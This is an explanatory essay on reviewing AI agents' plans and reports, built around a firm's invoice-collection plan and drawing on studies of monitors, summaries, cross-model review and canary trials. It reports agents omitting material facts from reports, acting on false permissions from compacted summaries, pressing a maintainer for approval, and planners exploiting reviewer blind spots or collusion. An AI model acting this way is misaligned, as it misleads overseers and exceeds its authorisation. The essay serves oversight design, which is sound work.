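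Sun and colleagues give examples of accurate statements that leave out what matters. They adapted five documented problems from automated research and gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, Codex had to compare a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. A Windows permission error blocked the normal way of running the problems, so Codex switched to fallback code that ran them one after another. This code also drew its random numbers differently from the baseline, which made the comparison less fair. Codex disclosed the fallback and reported that the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, was unchanged, but it did not mention that the random numbers had changed. In another case, a check on an outside service passed because the code reused a stored response instead of contacting the service.

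The researchers then added a procedure that made Codex inspect the underlying code and logs before reporting. Codex then found and disclosed the problem in all five cases. When it reran the search comparison correctly, the new method still performed better, so the omission had not changed the conclusion. Codex ran each case only once with the procedure and once without, which is enough to illustrate the problem but not to show how well the procedure works.

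A larger part of the study tested whether a separate monitor could find such decisions in 100 real coding sessions where the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor was given the session history up to the objection and had to name the decision that most needed the user's attention, with evidence. The eight models tested as monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. When software first organised the history into a graph of related actions, the range rose to 37% to 61%. The data include only decisions that a user noticed, and those that no user noticed may well be harder to find.

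False alarms are another problem. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 88% of those that didn't, which is hardly better than flagging everything. GLM-5.3, the most selective of the three models in this test, flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without, with the help of the graph. A firm could use such a monitor to direct a person's attention, but it would still miss nearly half of the sessions that person should see.

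### From record to summary

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent working on a long task usually has to summarise its progress, discard most of the earlier history and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The next instance of the agent reads the summary as its own notes, and often no person reads it.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether these summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nobody had given. The main experiments used small open-weight models on artificial office and coding tasks. One of these tasks, merging duplicate customer records, also appears in the invoice plan. Each task had a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do and a log of events, both kept outside the model, so Chu could check the summary against them.

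In one run, a colleague approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary recorded the approval as still standing, subject to a condition about a maintenance window. The successor agent, working from that summary, renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the successor did not rename the folder in any run.

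In a set of new tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries contained false permissions and 1.2% contained false restrictions. The other model's rates were 1.3% and 2.4%. The true rates are probably higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged, and two people who checked a sample judged more of them faulty than the AI readers had. Of 42 false permissions on tasks that Chu had held back for testing, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone with no authority to approve anything, both mistakes that people in offices also make.

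Successor agents that started from a summary containing a false permission took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. They did so in 7 of 120 runs when filler replaced the false sentences, and in none when they had the full history. Chu made this comparison after seeing the data, and a later, smaller set showed a weaker effect that may be due to chance. For the worse of the two models, the estimated rate is very roughly one unauthorised action per 400 handoffs, on tasks designed to include a tempting forbidden action. Two much larger models never acted on the false permissions in their summaries, but nearly all of those permissions came from a single type of task, on which the small model's successors rarely acted on them either.

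A false restriction does less harm, but it can make the agent ask the manager for approval it doesn't need, which adds to the prompts that tire approvers out. Removing these restrictions from the summary made little difference in the planned test. Successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restriction and 119 without it, perhaps because they still didn't know which target they were allowed to act on. Stating the correct permission reduced the number to 43.

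Improving the agents' standing instructions also helped and took fewer resources. The instructions contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that limited the requirement to actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before. Chu warns that the new sentence could suppress necessary requests where the requirements are not written down, as is the case in many offices.

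In the invoice plan, the manager might let the executor refer any unresponsive account to the collector, then exclude one large customer after a phone call. If compaction keeps the permission but drops the exception, the successor will treat that customer like the rest. The final summary to the manager can also omit important details. "All late payers contacted, a third have paid" could be accurate but leave out the legal threat that made them pay.

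### What people notice in a finished run

A careful manager could look past the summary and check the results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed a task correctly. Every run contained an error. In some sessions, participants saw only a chat window with the request, a list of completed steps and the results. In others, they could also open a graph of what the agent had done, with the inputs and outputs of each step. Participants judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph and 15 of 23 with it. The benefit depended on the error:

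| Error in the run | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destination | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books had no sheet of their own | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old customer reviews again as new | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error was visible in the structure, as a missing branch or a wrong connection, and least when someone had to question a fact. A graph of the invoice plan might show that the executor never checked for recent payments, but the email step would look the same whatever the email contained.

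The first two errors in the table came from the prompt, which the agent had followed. Comparing the agent's actions with the approved text would not have caught these errors, because the text itself was wrong. To catch them, participants had to remember the purpose of the task.

How people checked mattered at least as much as what they could see. Participants who compared sources with each other, such as the request with the results, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the outputs. One participant who missed an error had seen three CVs go in and three rows come out. They likened this to trusting the summary on a bank statement without checking each entry.

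The study is small, and every run contained errors, so the results can't show whether the graph made people better judges or only more suspicious. The graph is also one more summary of the agent's log, built by an AI model, although the software tied its steps to actions the agent had taken.

### Writing limits into the plan

One remedy is to leave the executor less to fill in. A typed plan replaces sentences with fields that software can check, much as an order form differs from a letter. The second step of the invoice plan might become:

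- **Action:** send one email per customer.
- **Recipients:** customers on Monday's list whose invoice is still unpaid at the moment of sending.
- **Text:** the attached reminder, unchanged except for name, invoice number and amount.
- **Other contact:** none.
- **Valid until:** Friday at 17:00.

A program in front of the email system can refuse anything outside these limits. It would block the legal threat, because the text would not match the reminder, and it would block demands to the 60 customers who have paid. The form also sets how far the executor may adapt. The executor can retry a failed connection, but it needs a new approval to phone anyone.

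Limits cover only what somebody thought to limit, and gaps are hard to spot. In another test, Sun and colleagues deleted 484 requirements from the documentation of working software and asked monitors to identify what was missing. The best model scored 0.49 without the graph and 0.56 with it, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented gaps and gives 1 for a perfect result. Those monitors could read the finished code, which contained the missing behaviour, whereas a manager who reviews a plan before anyone has carried it out has no finished work to compare it with.

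Some decisions are also hard to put into fields. The firm could allow a merge only if two records share a tax number, but it would then keep every duplicate that lacks one. A more flexible rule would return the judgement to the executor. As the fields multiply, the plan turns into a program. The firm could then review and test it as software, but it would lose the flexibility that made an AI executor attractive, and the manager would have more to read.

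### Letting approvals lapse

An approval can also have conditions that end it. It might lapse on Friday evening, or if the number of late payers changes by more than 5%, or if the executor revises the plan. Approvals on code-hosting services already work roughly this way.

When an approval lapses, the lapse has to be enforced outside the executor's own notes. When Chu planted a false approval in otherwise sound summaries, successor agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the correct permissions while leaving the false sentence in only reduced this to 42 runs. Removing the false sentence reduced it to 1. Chu used the ledger to measure unauthorised actions and did not block them, but a firm could have its email and payment systems check such a ledger before every action. Those systems would then block an action whose approval had been withdrawn, even if the executor still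 treated the approval as valid.

An approval that lapses when its conditions fail protects only against changes that someone anticipated and a system can detect. The firm may learn from a phone call that a customer is close to bankruptcy, and no condition checked against the ledger would detect that. Conditions that are too sensitive bring back approval fatigue, because the manager must approve the plan again after each lapse. An approval may also lapse partway through the work. If the executor has moved only half of the customers to 30-day terms, the firm is left with a mix of terms that nobody chose, which may be worse than either finishing or never starting.

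### Taking the record from the systems acted upon

The closest equivalent to software monitoring is a record that the executor doesn't write. The mail server can log which emails it delivered and what they contained, the customer database can log every change to a record, and the collector can confirm which accounts it received. Such records would have revealed the 90 bounced emails. They need to come from the system that receives the action. In the Codex example, a log of successful checks would not have helped, but the outside service's own log would have shown that it received no request.

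These systems record events without their meaning. The database log shows that somebody merged records 2,117 and 3,408, but not that they belong to different companies. If the collector phones a customer, the firm's own systems record nothing about the call. A complete record also soon grows too long to read. One participant in *From Review to Reuse* did not check the final sheet because it had so many entries. A firm that asks an AI model to summarise the mail server's log is again trusting a summary, although it can check this one against a source the executor didn't write.

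A manager can quickly read a random sample of the executor's emails. If every email contains the legal threat, the manager will find it in the first one. But if the executor wrote each email separately and only 5% contain the threat, a manager who reads ten has about a 60% chance of missing it, and would have to read nearly 60 to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

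## When the author works against the review

A manager who reads a random sample of the executor's emails will probably find a mistake that appears in many of them. The manager is less likely to find it if the author can guess what the manager will look at, or if training has favoured plans that pass this kind of check. The remaining faults then tend to be ones that reviewers don't look for.

Software teams have controls against hostile authors, but ordinary change management treats such authors as exceptions. Its gates are mainly for catching mistakes by honest colleagues, and a team that discovers an attacker removes the account and carries on. With an AI planner, every plan may be shaped to win approval, because training may have rewarded the planner for getting plans approved.

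### Hostile authors in software

Segregation of duties, an old control against dishonest staff, divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. In software, developers are not allowed to approve their own changes, and sometimes a third person releases them. A dishonest developer then has to recruit an accomplice or fool a colleague.

With signed provenance, the build system records which source code it used and how it built the program, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, so users can tell if someone has since swapped or altered the program.

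Both controls establish who did what. Somebody still has to judge whether the code is harmful, and neither control helps much if the attacker holds the trusted role.

Someone using the name "Jia Tan" worked diligently for more than two years on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). Several people pressed the existing maintainer to accept the newcomer, complaining that he was too slow with patches. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer, with a say in what goes into a release, and then hid a backdoor in a part of XZ that the remote-login program on Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora loads. The backdoor waited for secret commands at the start of a login session.

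O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* points out that this attack put a corrupt maintainer in place. Most attacks of this kind instead slip bad code past a maintainer. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who founded the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was the person authorised to publish the software. A signature on the release would therefore have been genuine. Segregation of duties would have required a second, independent person with time to read the code, and the project was short of such people.

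The XZ backdoor got through review. Andres Freund, an engineer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed odd behaviour in running systems, investigated, and raised the alarm in 2024 before the compromised version had spread widely. O'Reilly reports that the backdoor never did any damage. The method was not unique to XZ. In mid-April, after a failed takeover attempt elsewhere, two open-source foundations issued an alert about takeovers by social engineering, which Openwall (2024) passed on to its security mailing list.

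Review did better with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether kernel reviewers would accept deliberately faulty patches. They sent five patches from two false accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later found that none of the deliberately bad code had reached the main version of the kernel.

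Five patches are too few to estimate a catch rate. A rejection also doesn't prove that the reviewer saw the planted fault, since maintainers reject patches for many reasons.

The university had submitted nearly 400 patches since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. When more suspicious patches arrived in April 2021, a senior developer asked the community to stop accepting the university's work and to review all of it again. As far as the board could tell, the new patches were sent in good faith. LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* says the board's report covers both accidentally and deliberately buggy patches. The two are hard to tell apart from the code alone. The list of authors was also incomplete, and the university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board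 findings* (2021) added a visiting student who had sent four patches from a private address.

Treating hostile authors as exceptions is reasonable when a project has many contributors and most of them are honest. A firm may have a single planner write all its plans. If the firm discovers that the planner has exploited weaknesses in the review, it has no honest majority to rely on and must re-examine every earlier plan, as the kernel developers did with the 400 patches. A good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Jia Tan's two years of useful patches gave little basis for predicting what Jia Tan would do as a maintainer.

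### Error, reward and intent

A planner can defeat review because it makes an honest error, because training or selection has rewarded it for getting approval, or because it intends to mislead. Any of these could lead the invoice plan to include the same false statement, for example that shorter payment terms "should have little effect on customer retention".

The planner may be wrong, perhaps because its information comes from industries where 30 days is normal. Honest errors will sometimes understate the risk to retention and sometimes overstate it. Better information, or a reader who knows the customers, will usually correct them.

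The planner's developers may have trained it on plans that managers approved in the past. Managers preferred plans that forecast a lot of cash and didn't dwell on lost customers, so training made reassuring sentences more likely. Unlike exceptions that a summary drops by accident, these omissions all favour approval. This can happen even if the planner has no model of the manager and no aim to deceive anyone. Similarly, an advertiser who generates a thousand headlines at random and keeps those that get the most clicks will end up with misleading headlines.

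A planner that intends to mislead has some aim of its own and writes the sentence because it expects the manager to believe it. This case is the closest to the XZ attacker and the hardest to establish from a plan.

The difference matters most when the firm improves its review. Suppose the manager starts to check every claim about retention. Honest errors on that subject decline and stay low. A planner that learned to please the old review will at first fail the new one, but if the firm retrains it on the new approvals, it may learn to exploit whatever the manager still doesn't check. A planner that intends to get around the review could adapt at once, and might behave well for as long as it expected checks. The firm can't easily tell from its plans which kind of planner it has, but it can protect itself against rewarded errors without deciding whether an AI system has intentions.

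### What picking the best-scored plan does

Selection can favour a reviewer's mistakes even if the planner has never been trained on approvals. Suppose it writes *n* plans, the reviewer scores each one, and the firm carries out the plan with the highest score. Each score has two parts:

score = true value + reviewer's error

Suppose a plan's true value and the reviewer's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of £10,000, and the errors average zero. The scores are then right on average for plans picked at random, but not for the winner, which is picked because it scored highest. A plan can score high because it is good or because the reviewer overrated it. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the winner's advantage over the average plan.

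The size of the advantage depends on how many plans compete. Scores have a standard deviation of about £14,140, which is £10,000 times the square root of two. The highest of 10 normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above it.

| Plans compared | Winner's average score | Its true value | Reviewer's error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
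| 10 | £21,760 | £10,880 | £10,880 |
| 100 | £35,460 | £17,730 | £17,730 |

Comparing plans is still worthwhile, since the best-scored of 100 plans is worth £17,730 more than an average one. But it is a mistake to believe the score, because the gain it implies is twice the actual gain.

A less reliable reviewer makes this worse, because the chosen plan is worth less even though it scores higher. The error's share of the advantage is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the scores. If the errors have a spread of £20,000, this share rises from a half to four fifths. The highest-scoring of 100 plans then scores about £56,070 above average but is worth only about £11,210 more than average.

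The more alike a planner's proposals are in quality, the more the choice between them depends on which one the reviewer overrates. If the reviewer's errors are occasionally larger than any real difference in quality, a longer search will mainly find plans the reviewer has badly overrated, and the winner may be hardly better than an average plan.

Resubmission is another form of selection. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a certain fault, and the planner rewords the plan after each rejection. If every reading is independent, the chance that the fault gets through within ten attempts is about 89%. A manager's readings aren't independent, because a manager who has noticed a fault will look for it next time, but an automatic reviewer that starts afresh with every version keeps no record of the faults it found before.

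In the calculation above, choosing among finished plans leaves the reviewer's errors averaging zero over all the plans the planner writes. Training on approvals can raise that average, because it makes the kinds of plan the reviewer overrates more common. Even a plan with no competitors then gets an inflated score on average.

### When the evaluator is too generous

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulates a gate whose evaluator is too generous. The gate reviews updates that an agent proposes to its own configuration, such as a new prompt, rather than plans for acting on the world, and no real agent took part. The simulation is still a useful illustration of how a small bias can suddenly become a large problem.

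Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had 10 candidate updates, and each update had an even chance of being harmful. A beneficial update raised performance by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The gate accepted an update if there was statistical confidence that the improvement was at least 0.05. A "naive" version of the gate treated the evaluator's scores as accurate, and Lonkar varied how much the evaluator overrated the updates.

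| Evaluator's optimism | How a harmful update scores on average | Campaigns in which the naive gate accepted a harmful update |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 of 3,000 |
| 0.25 | +0.15 | 2,997 of 3,000 |

The jump occurs because an optimism of 0.10 isn't enough to lift a harmful update past the 0.05 threshold, while 0.25 lifts it well above. The three remaining campaigns probably had no harmful updates to accept. If each of a campaign's ten updates has even odds of being harmful, about one campaign in a thousand would have none. Increasing the observations per test from 5,000 to 80,000 didn't help, because it only produced a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

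Lonkar proposes calibrating the evaluator by comparing it with a more trustworthy reference procedure on a separate sample and subtracting the difference. The calibrated gate accepted no harmful updates in any of the main conditions, but with 5,000 observations it rejected between a quarter and a half of the beneficial ones. It also depended on a representative calibration sample. When the evaluator's optimistic bias was 0.25 in the real test but only 0.05 in the calibration sample, the gate accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

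Lonkar chose the effects and the biases, so the results don't show how generous real evaluators are. They do suggest why calibration would be hard for plans. One of Lonkar's worked examples needs about 85,000 observations to test the first candidate on a single measure. A firm can run a new prompt on thousands of test cases, but it has only one set of customers on which to try shorter payment terms, and it may need a year to measure the effect on retention reliably. The firm could calibrate its reviewer on old plans with known outcomes, if it has enough of them. But if it has since trained the planner on the reviewer's approvals, the new plans may exploit reviewer errors that the old plans rarely triggered.

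### Signs of the problem in current systems

Recent findings on the most capable models make it harder to assume that all errors are honest. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's figure depends on how METR counts the model's cheating. A firm that scores its planner on cash collected must also decide which results deserve credit, and will often not know which ones are in doubt.

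In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute described an agent that pressed an open-source maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. The maintainer of XZ faced similar pressure, although an agent may press for approval only because approval is the next step in its task. One case can't show how common this is, and here the human gate worked.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and this text can help show whether a planner made a mistake or knowingly left something out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. As the reasoning becomes less informative, a reviewer has little to go on except the plan and, later, its results.

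None of these findings is about business plans, and only a small part of the evidence is about intent. But reward alone could produce both cheating and pressing for approval, so a firm doesn't need to believe that planners scheme to take these behaviours seriously.

### Whether diverse critics solve the problem

Drexler's open agency model addresses untrustworthy planners by having separate and diverse critics examine their plans. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that a misleading plan survives only if the critics go along with it. Such collusion is fragile when there are many participants with different histories and opposing objectives, when they communicate little and have limited shared knowledge of the situation, and when their decisions don't form a repeated game. If collusion has to be complete to work, a single dissenting critic can ruin it. Drexler thinks developers would want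 most of these conditions anyway, because varied critics also give better answers.

This is a good argument about collusion, but an ordinary firm might meet few of the conditions that make collusion hard. It may have one planner and one critic, both running on the same model, that handle similar plans every week and have access to the results of earlier ones. The essay lists small numbers, similarity and repeated, observable decisions among the things that make collusion easier.

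Critics can also fail together without colluding. If they share a blind spot, each can examine the plan honestly and still miss the same fault. The argument then depends on how much the available models differ, which several studies have measured.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly, accurate models had more strongly correlated errors than weak ones, even when they came from different developers. When a model acted as judge, it marked a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

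*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a stronger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

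How many opinions does a panel of models really provide? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put the question to nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number of effectively independent votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like these could not raise that above about 2.6. Choosing judges from different developers barely helped, because pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every task. The tasks were short classifications, some of which people also disagree about. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ when models judge open-ended writing or review code.

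Forecasts are closer to the judgements a plan reviewer has to make. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This figure probably overstates how similarly the models judge, because their errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular belief. The models were also older. Still, Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

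These correlations matter for the selection effect because an obvious defence is to have a second reviewer score the winning plan. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the new score will on average reveal the whole overstatement, which is £17,730 in the example with 100 plans. If the errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.39, the second reviewer will overrate the winner by about £6,900 on average. At 0.77 the figure is about £13,700, so the second score repeats most of the first reviewer's error. The correlations come from different kinds of task, so these amounts only illustrate how quickly a second review becomes less useful as the correlation rises.

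Studies of actual review are more encouraging, though they suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its difference from the author. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the model that wrote the material. The study is small, and even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors.

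In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex's work improved a great deal when Claude reviewed it, but also when Codex reviewed it itself. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it broke 13 correct solutions and repaired 3 faulty ones. If having a different model as reviewer were what mattered, both mixed pairs should have improved. A reviewer that can only approve or reject could not have broken the code, but it could have rejected good work for the same mistaken reasons.

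Critics are more useful if the firm treats their disagreement as a warning and doesn't simply count votes. This is closer to what Drexler proposes, and Kohli's figures for 1,000 items allow a comparison:

| Rule | Items settled by the models | Wrong among those | Items sent to a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept the majority view | 1,000 | 280 | 0 |
| Accept only unanimous views | 319 | 29 | 681 |

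Requiring unanimity cuts undetected errors by about nine tenths. Even so, 9% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never all make the same mistake. The rule also sends two thirds of the items to a person, who will tire of reviewing them. That share would presumably be lower for plans that are clearly good or bad.

In all these studies, the authors had not been optimised against the critics. If a firm trains its planner on the critics' verdicts, the plans will drift towards whatever the critics overrate. A blind spot that the critics share is the easiest to exploit, because a bad plan that falls within it gets past all of them. Keeping one critic out of the training would help only to the extent that its errors differ from the others'. A database query that counts how many of the 150 accounts on the collector's list have already paid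 is a simpler critic than any of these models, but it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

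## Trying a change on a small part first

Reviewers who share a blind spot may all overrate the same plan. Software teams use canaries, which are trials on a small share of real customers, to find faults that reviewers missed. A canary can reveal a fault even when every reviewer missed it, because the result doesn't depend on their opinions, provided that the trial is large enough and resembles the full release.

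### What a canary needs

Google illustrates the arithmetic with a faulty release that fails 20% of the requests it handles. If the team sends it only 5% of the traffic, the share of all requests that fail is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1%. The team learns about the fault quickly, because there is a 96% chance that at least one of the first 14 requests will fail. But the team has to count the canary's failures separately. Anyone who watched only the total for the whole service might take an extra 1% for ordinary noise.

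The method has four requirements:

1. The work consists of many similar units, so that 5% of it is a small version of the whole.
2. A control runs at the same time.
3. The canary has little effect on the control.
4. The canary handles enough units, for long enough, to be a representative sample.

Web services usually meet all four. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that compares canaries with controls at Google, which evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and needs about five minutes of data for each. Davidovič and Beyer believe it has prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report that groups that don't use it have noticeably more, though those groups may differ in other ways. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) cites an estimate by Waze, the navigation app, that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including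 most of those that users notice. On that estimate, the other three quarters get past the canary or have nothing to do with releases. These are the companies' own estimates, and Davidovič and Beyer admit that it is very hard to measure the effect of an outage that never happened.

### Plans with many units and plans with one

The second step of the invoice plan, emailing 1,200 late payers, is the most like a software release. The firm can email a random 60 of them first and hold back the rest.

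Davidovich and Chamley recommend comparing a canary with a fresh copy of the old version that has the same start time, size and type of traffic, rather than with the whole existing service. For the invoice plan, the equivalent is a second random group of 60 who get the firm's usual reminder on the same day. If the firm compared the new email with no email, it would mostly measure the effect of sending any reminder.

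They also suggest running the comparison with the same version on both sides, to see how much the results differ by chance. The difference might discourage a firm that can only compare small groups. If 30% of customers normally pay within a week of a reminder, the payment rates of two groups of 60 who received identical emails would still differ by more than 8 percentage points about a third of the time.

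A trial also has to last at least as long as it takes to process one unit of work, as Google advises for canaries. A price lookup takes a fraction of a second, but a customer may take weeks to pay an invoice. Some harm takes longer to appear than any practical trial could last.

The right unit to sample isn't always obvious. The first step merges duplicate records, and a random 5% of records would contain both records from only 0.25% of the duplicate pairs (0.05 × 0.05). If there were 400 pairs, the trial would include about one. The firm would have to sample suspected pairs instead of individual records.

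Some plans have only one unit. A firm can't sign 5% of a contract. It could sign a smaller contract first, but the other side may behave differently when less money is at stake. The firm also can't limit a statement to 5% of its readers, because they can forward it to everyone else. It can compare such plans only with its earlier contracts and statements, which are probably few and not very similar.

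### When people outside the trial hear about it

Canaries in software can affect their controls too. In an example from Google, a client's first request goes to the canary, and the response changes the client's next request. If that request goes to the control, the canary has altered the control's behaviour. This kind of spillover is hard to avoid among people. A customer just moved to 30-day terms may well mention it to another who still has 60.

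Suppose 6% of customers on the new terms complain, compared with a usual rate of 1%. If the control group is unaffected, the trial will show a difference of 5 percentage points. But if the control group hears about the new terms and 3% of them complain because they expect to be next, the difference falls to 3 points, so the harm looks smaller even though it has spread. Checking absolute measures as well as the comparison, as Google advises, would help here because it would show that complaints in the control group have tripled.

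A pilot can also alert people who have reason to respond before the full release. If the firm sends its first few accounts to the debt collector, the other debtors may hear of it and pay, or they may take their business elsewhere. A competitor that learns about the 30-day terms can offer the firm's best customers 60 days. The later stages then run under different conditions from the pilot.

The firm can reduce spillover by trying the plan on a whole trade or region, but this leaves it with fewer independent observations. If the 1,200 late payers are split evenly among 20 trades, each trade has 60 customers. Those customers talk to each other and have good and bad months at the same time, so for many purposes they are closer to one observation than to 60.

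Overlapping trials can also contaminate each other's results, which is partly why Google strongly recommends running only one canary at a time. An AI planner can propose trials much faster than a firm could run them one by one. If a firm with a few thousand customers ran them concurrently, the same people would soon be in several trials.

### What a trial without complaints shows

Suppose the firm emails 60 customers and nobody complains. To see how much this shows, assume that each email has the same probability *p* of causing harm and that the emails are independent. The probability that *n* emails cause no harm is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean trial would be only 5% likely:

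(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment causes none.

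For 60 emails, the bound is 3/60, or 5%. The trial is therefore consistent with about 57 of the remaining 1,140 customers being harmed. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 clean trials, and it has only 1,200 late payers. A web service that receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 5% of them to a canary gets 3,000 trials in a minute.

The other steps of the plan have different numbers of units. The figures below use the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for very small samples.

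| Step | Customers in a 5% trial | Upper bound on the harm rate if no harm appears |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cut payment terms | 200 of 4,000 | 1.5% |
| Email late payers | 60 of 1,200 | 4.9% |
| Use a debt collector | 8 of 150 | 31% |

The firm has the weakest evidence about the harshest step, because it uses that step on the fewest customers. A higher confidence level raises the bounds. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels, and at 99% the 60 emails show only that the rate is below about 7.4%.

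These bounds also assume that the customers in the trial are like the rest. If five of the 1,200 late payers bring in half of the firm's income, a random sample of 60 has a 77% chance of missing all five. Adding a few large customers on purpose only partly solves this. The drug safety paper *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule applies to subgroups too, so each one needs its own sample. If three large customers receive the email and none complains, the harm rate among large customers could still be as high as 63%.

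Small trials are much better at catching faults that affect everyone than faults that affect only a few people. If every email has the wrong bank details, a handful of replies will probably reveal the mistake. Many software faults are like this, which is one reason canaries work so well. The rule of three matters most for harm that affects a few people and depends on facts about them.

It also matters how the firm looks for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was, how many patients it covered and for how long. "No complaints" is a weak measure by this standard, because an annoyed customer may tell nobody. Comparing canary with control doesn't solve the problem. Davidovič and Beyer report that their relative comparisons behave very badly on a metric that is normally zero, and the counts for most of the serious harms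 a plan could cause would normally be zero.

### Error budgets and very large losses

An error budget counts failures, on the assumption that they cost roughly the same. In Google's model, the worst case is that every request to the canary fails, so the size of the canary and the time it runs put a limit on the loss. Many plans have no such limit. Consider two firms that each carry out 1,000 plans in a year:

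| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plans that cause an incident | 10 | 10 |
| Incident rate | 1% | 1% |
| Losses from nine incidents | £9,000 | £9,000 |
| Loss from the tenth | £1,000 | £5,000,000 |
| Total loss | £10,000 | £5,009,000 |

If both firms have a budget that allows 1% of plans to fail, both have stayed within it, although Firm B has lost about 500 times as much. Counting the budget in pounds would show the difference, but only after the loss, and slowing down then doesn't help a firm that the loss has bankrupted. Suppose one plan in 1,000 causes a loss this large and Firm B carries out 100 plans a quarter. In about nine quarters out of ten it will have no such loss, and its record will look like Firm A's.

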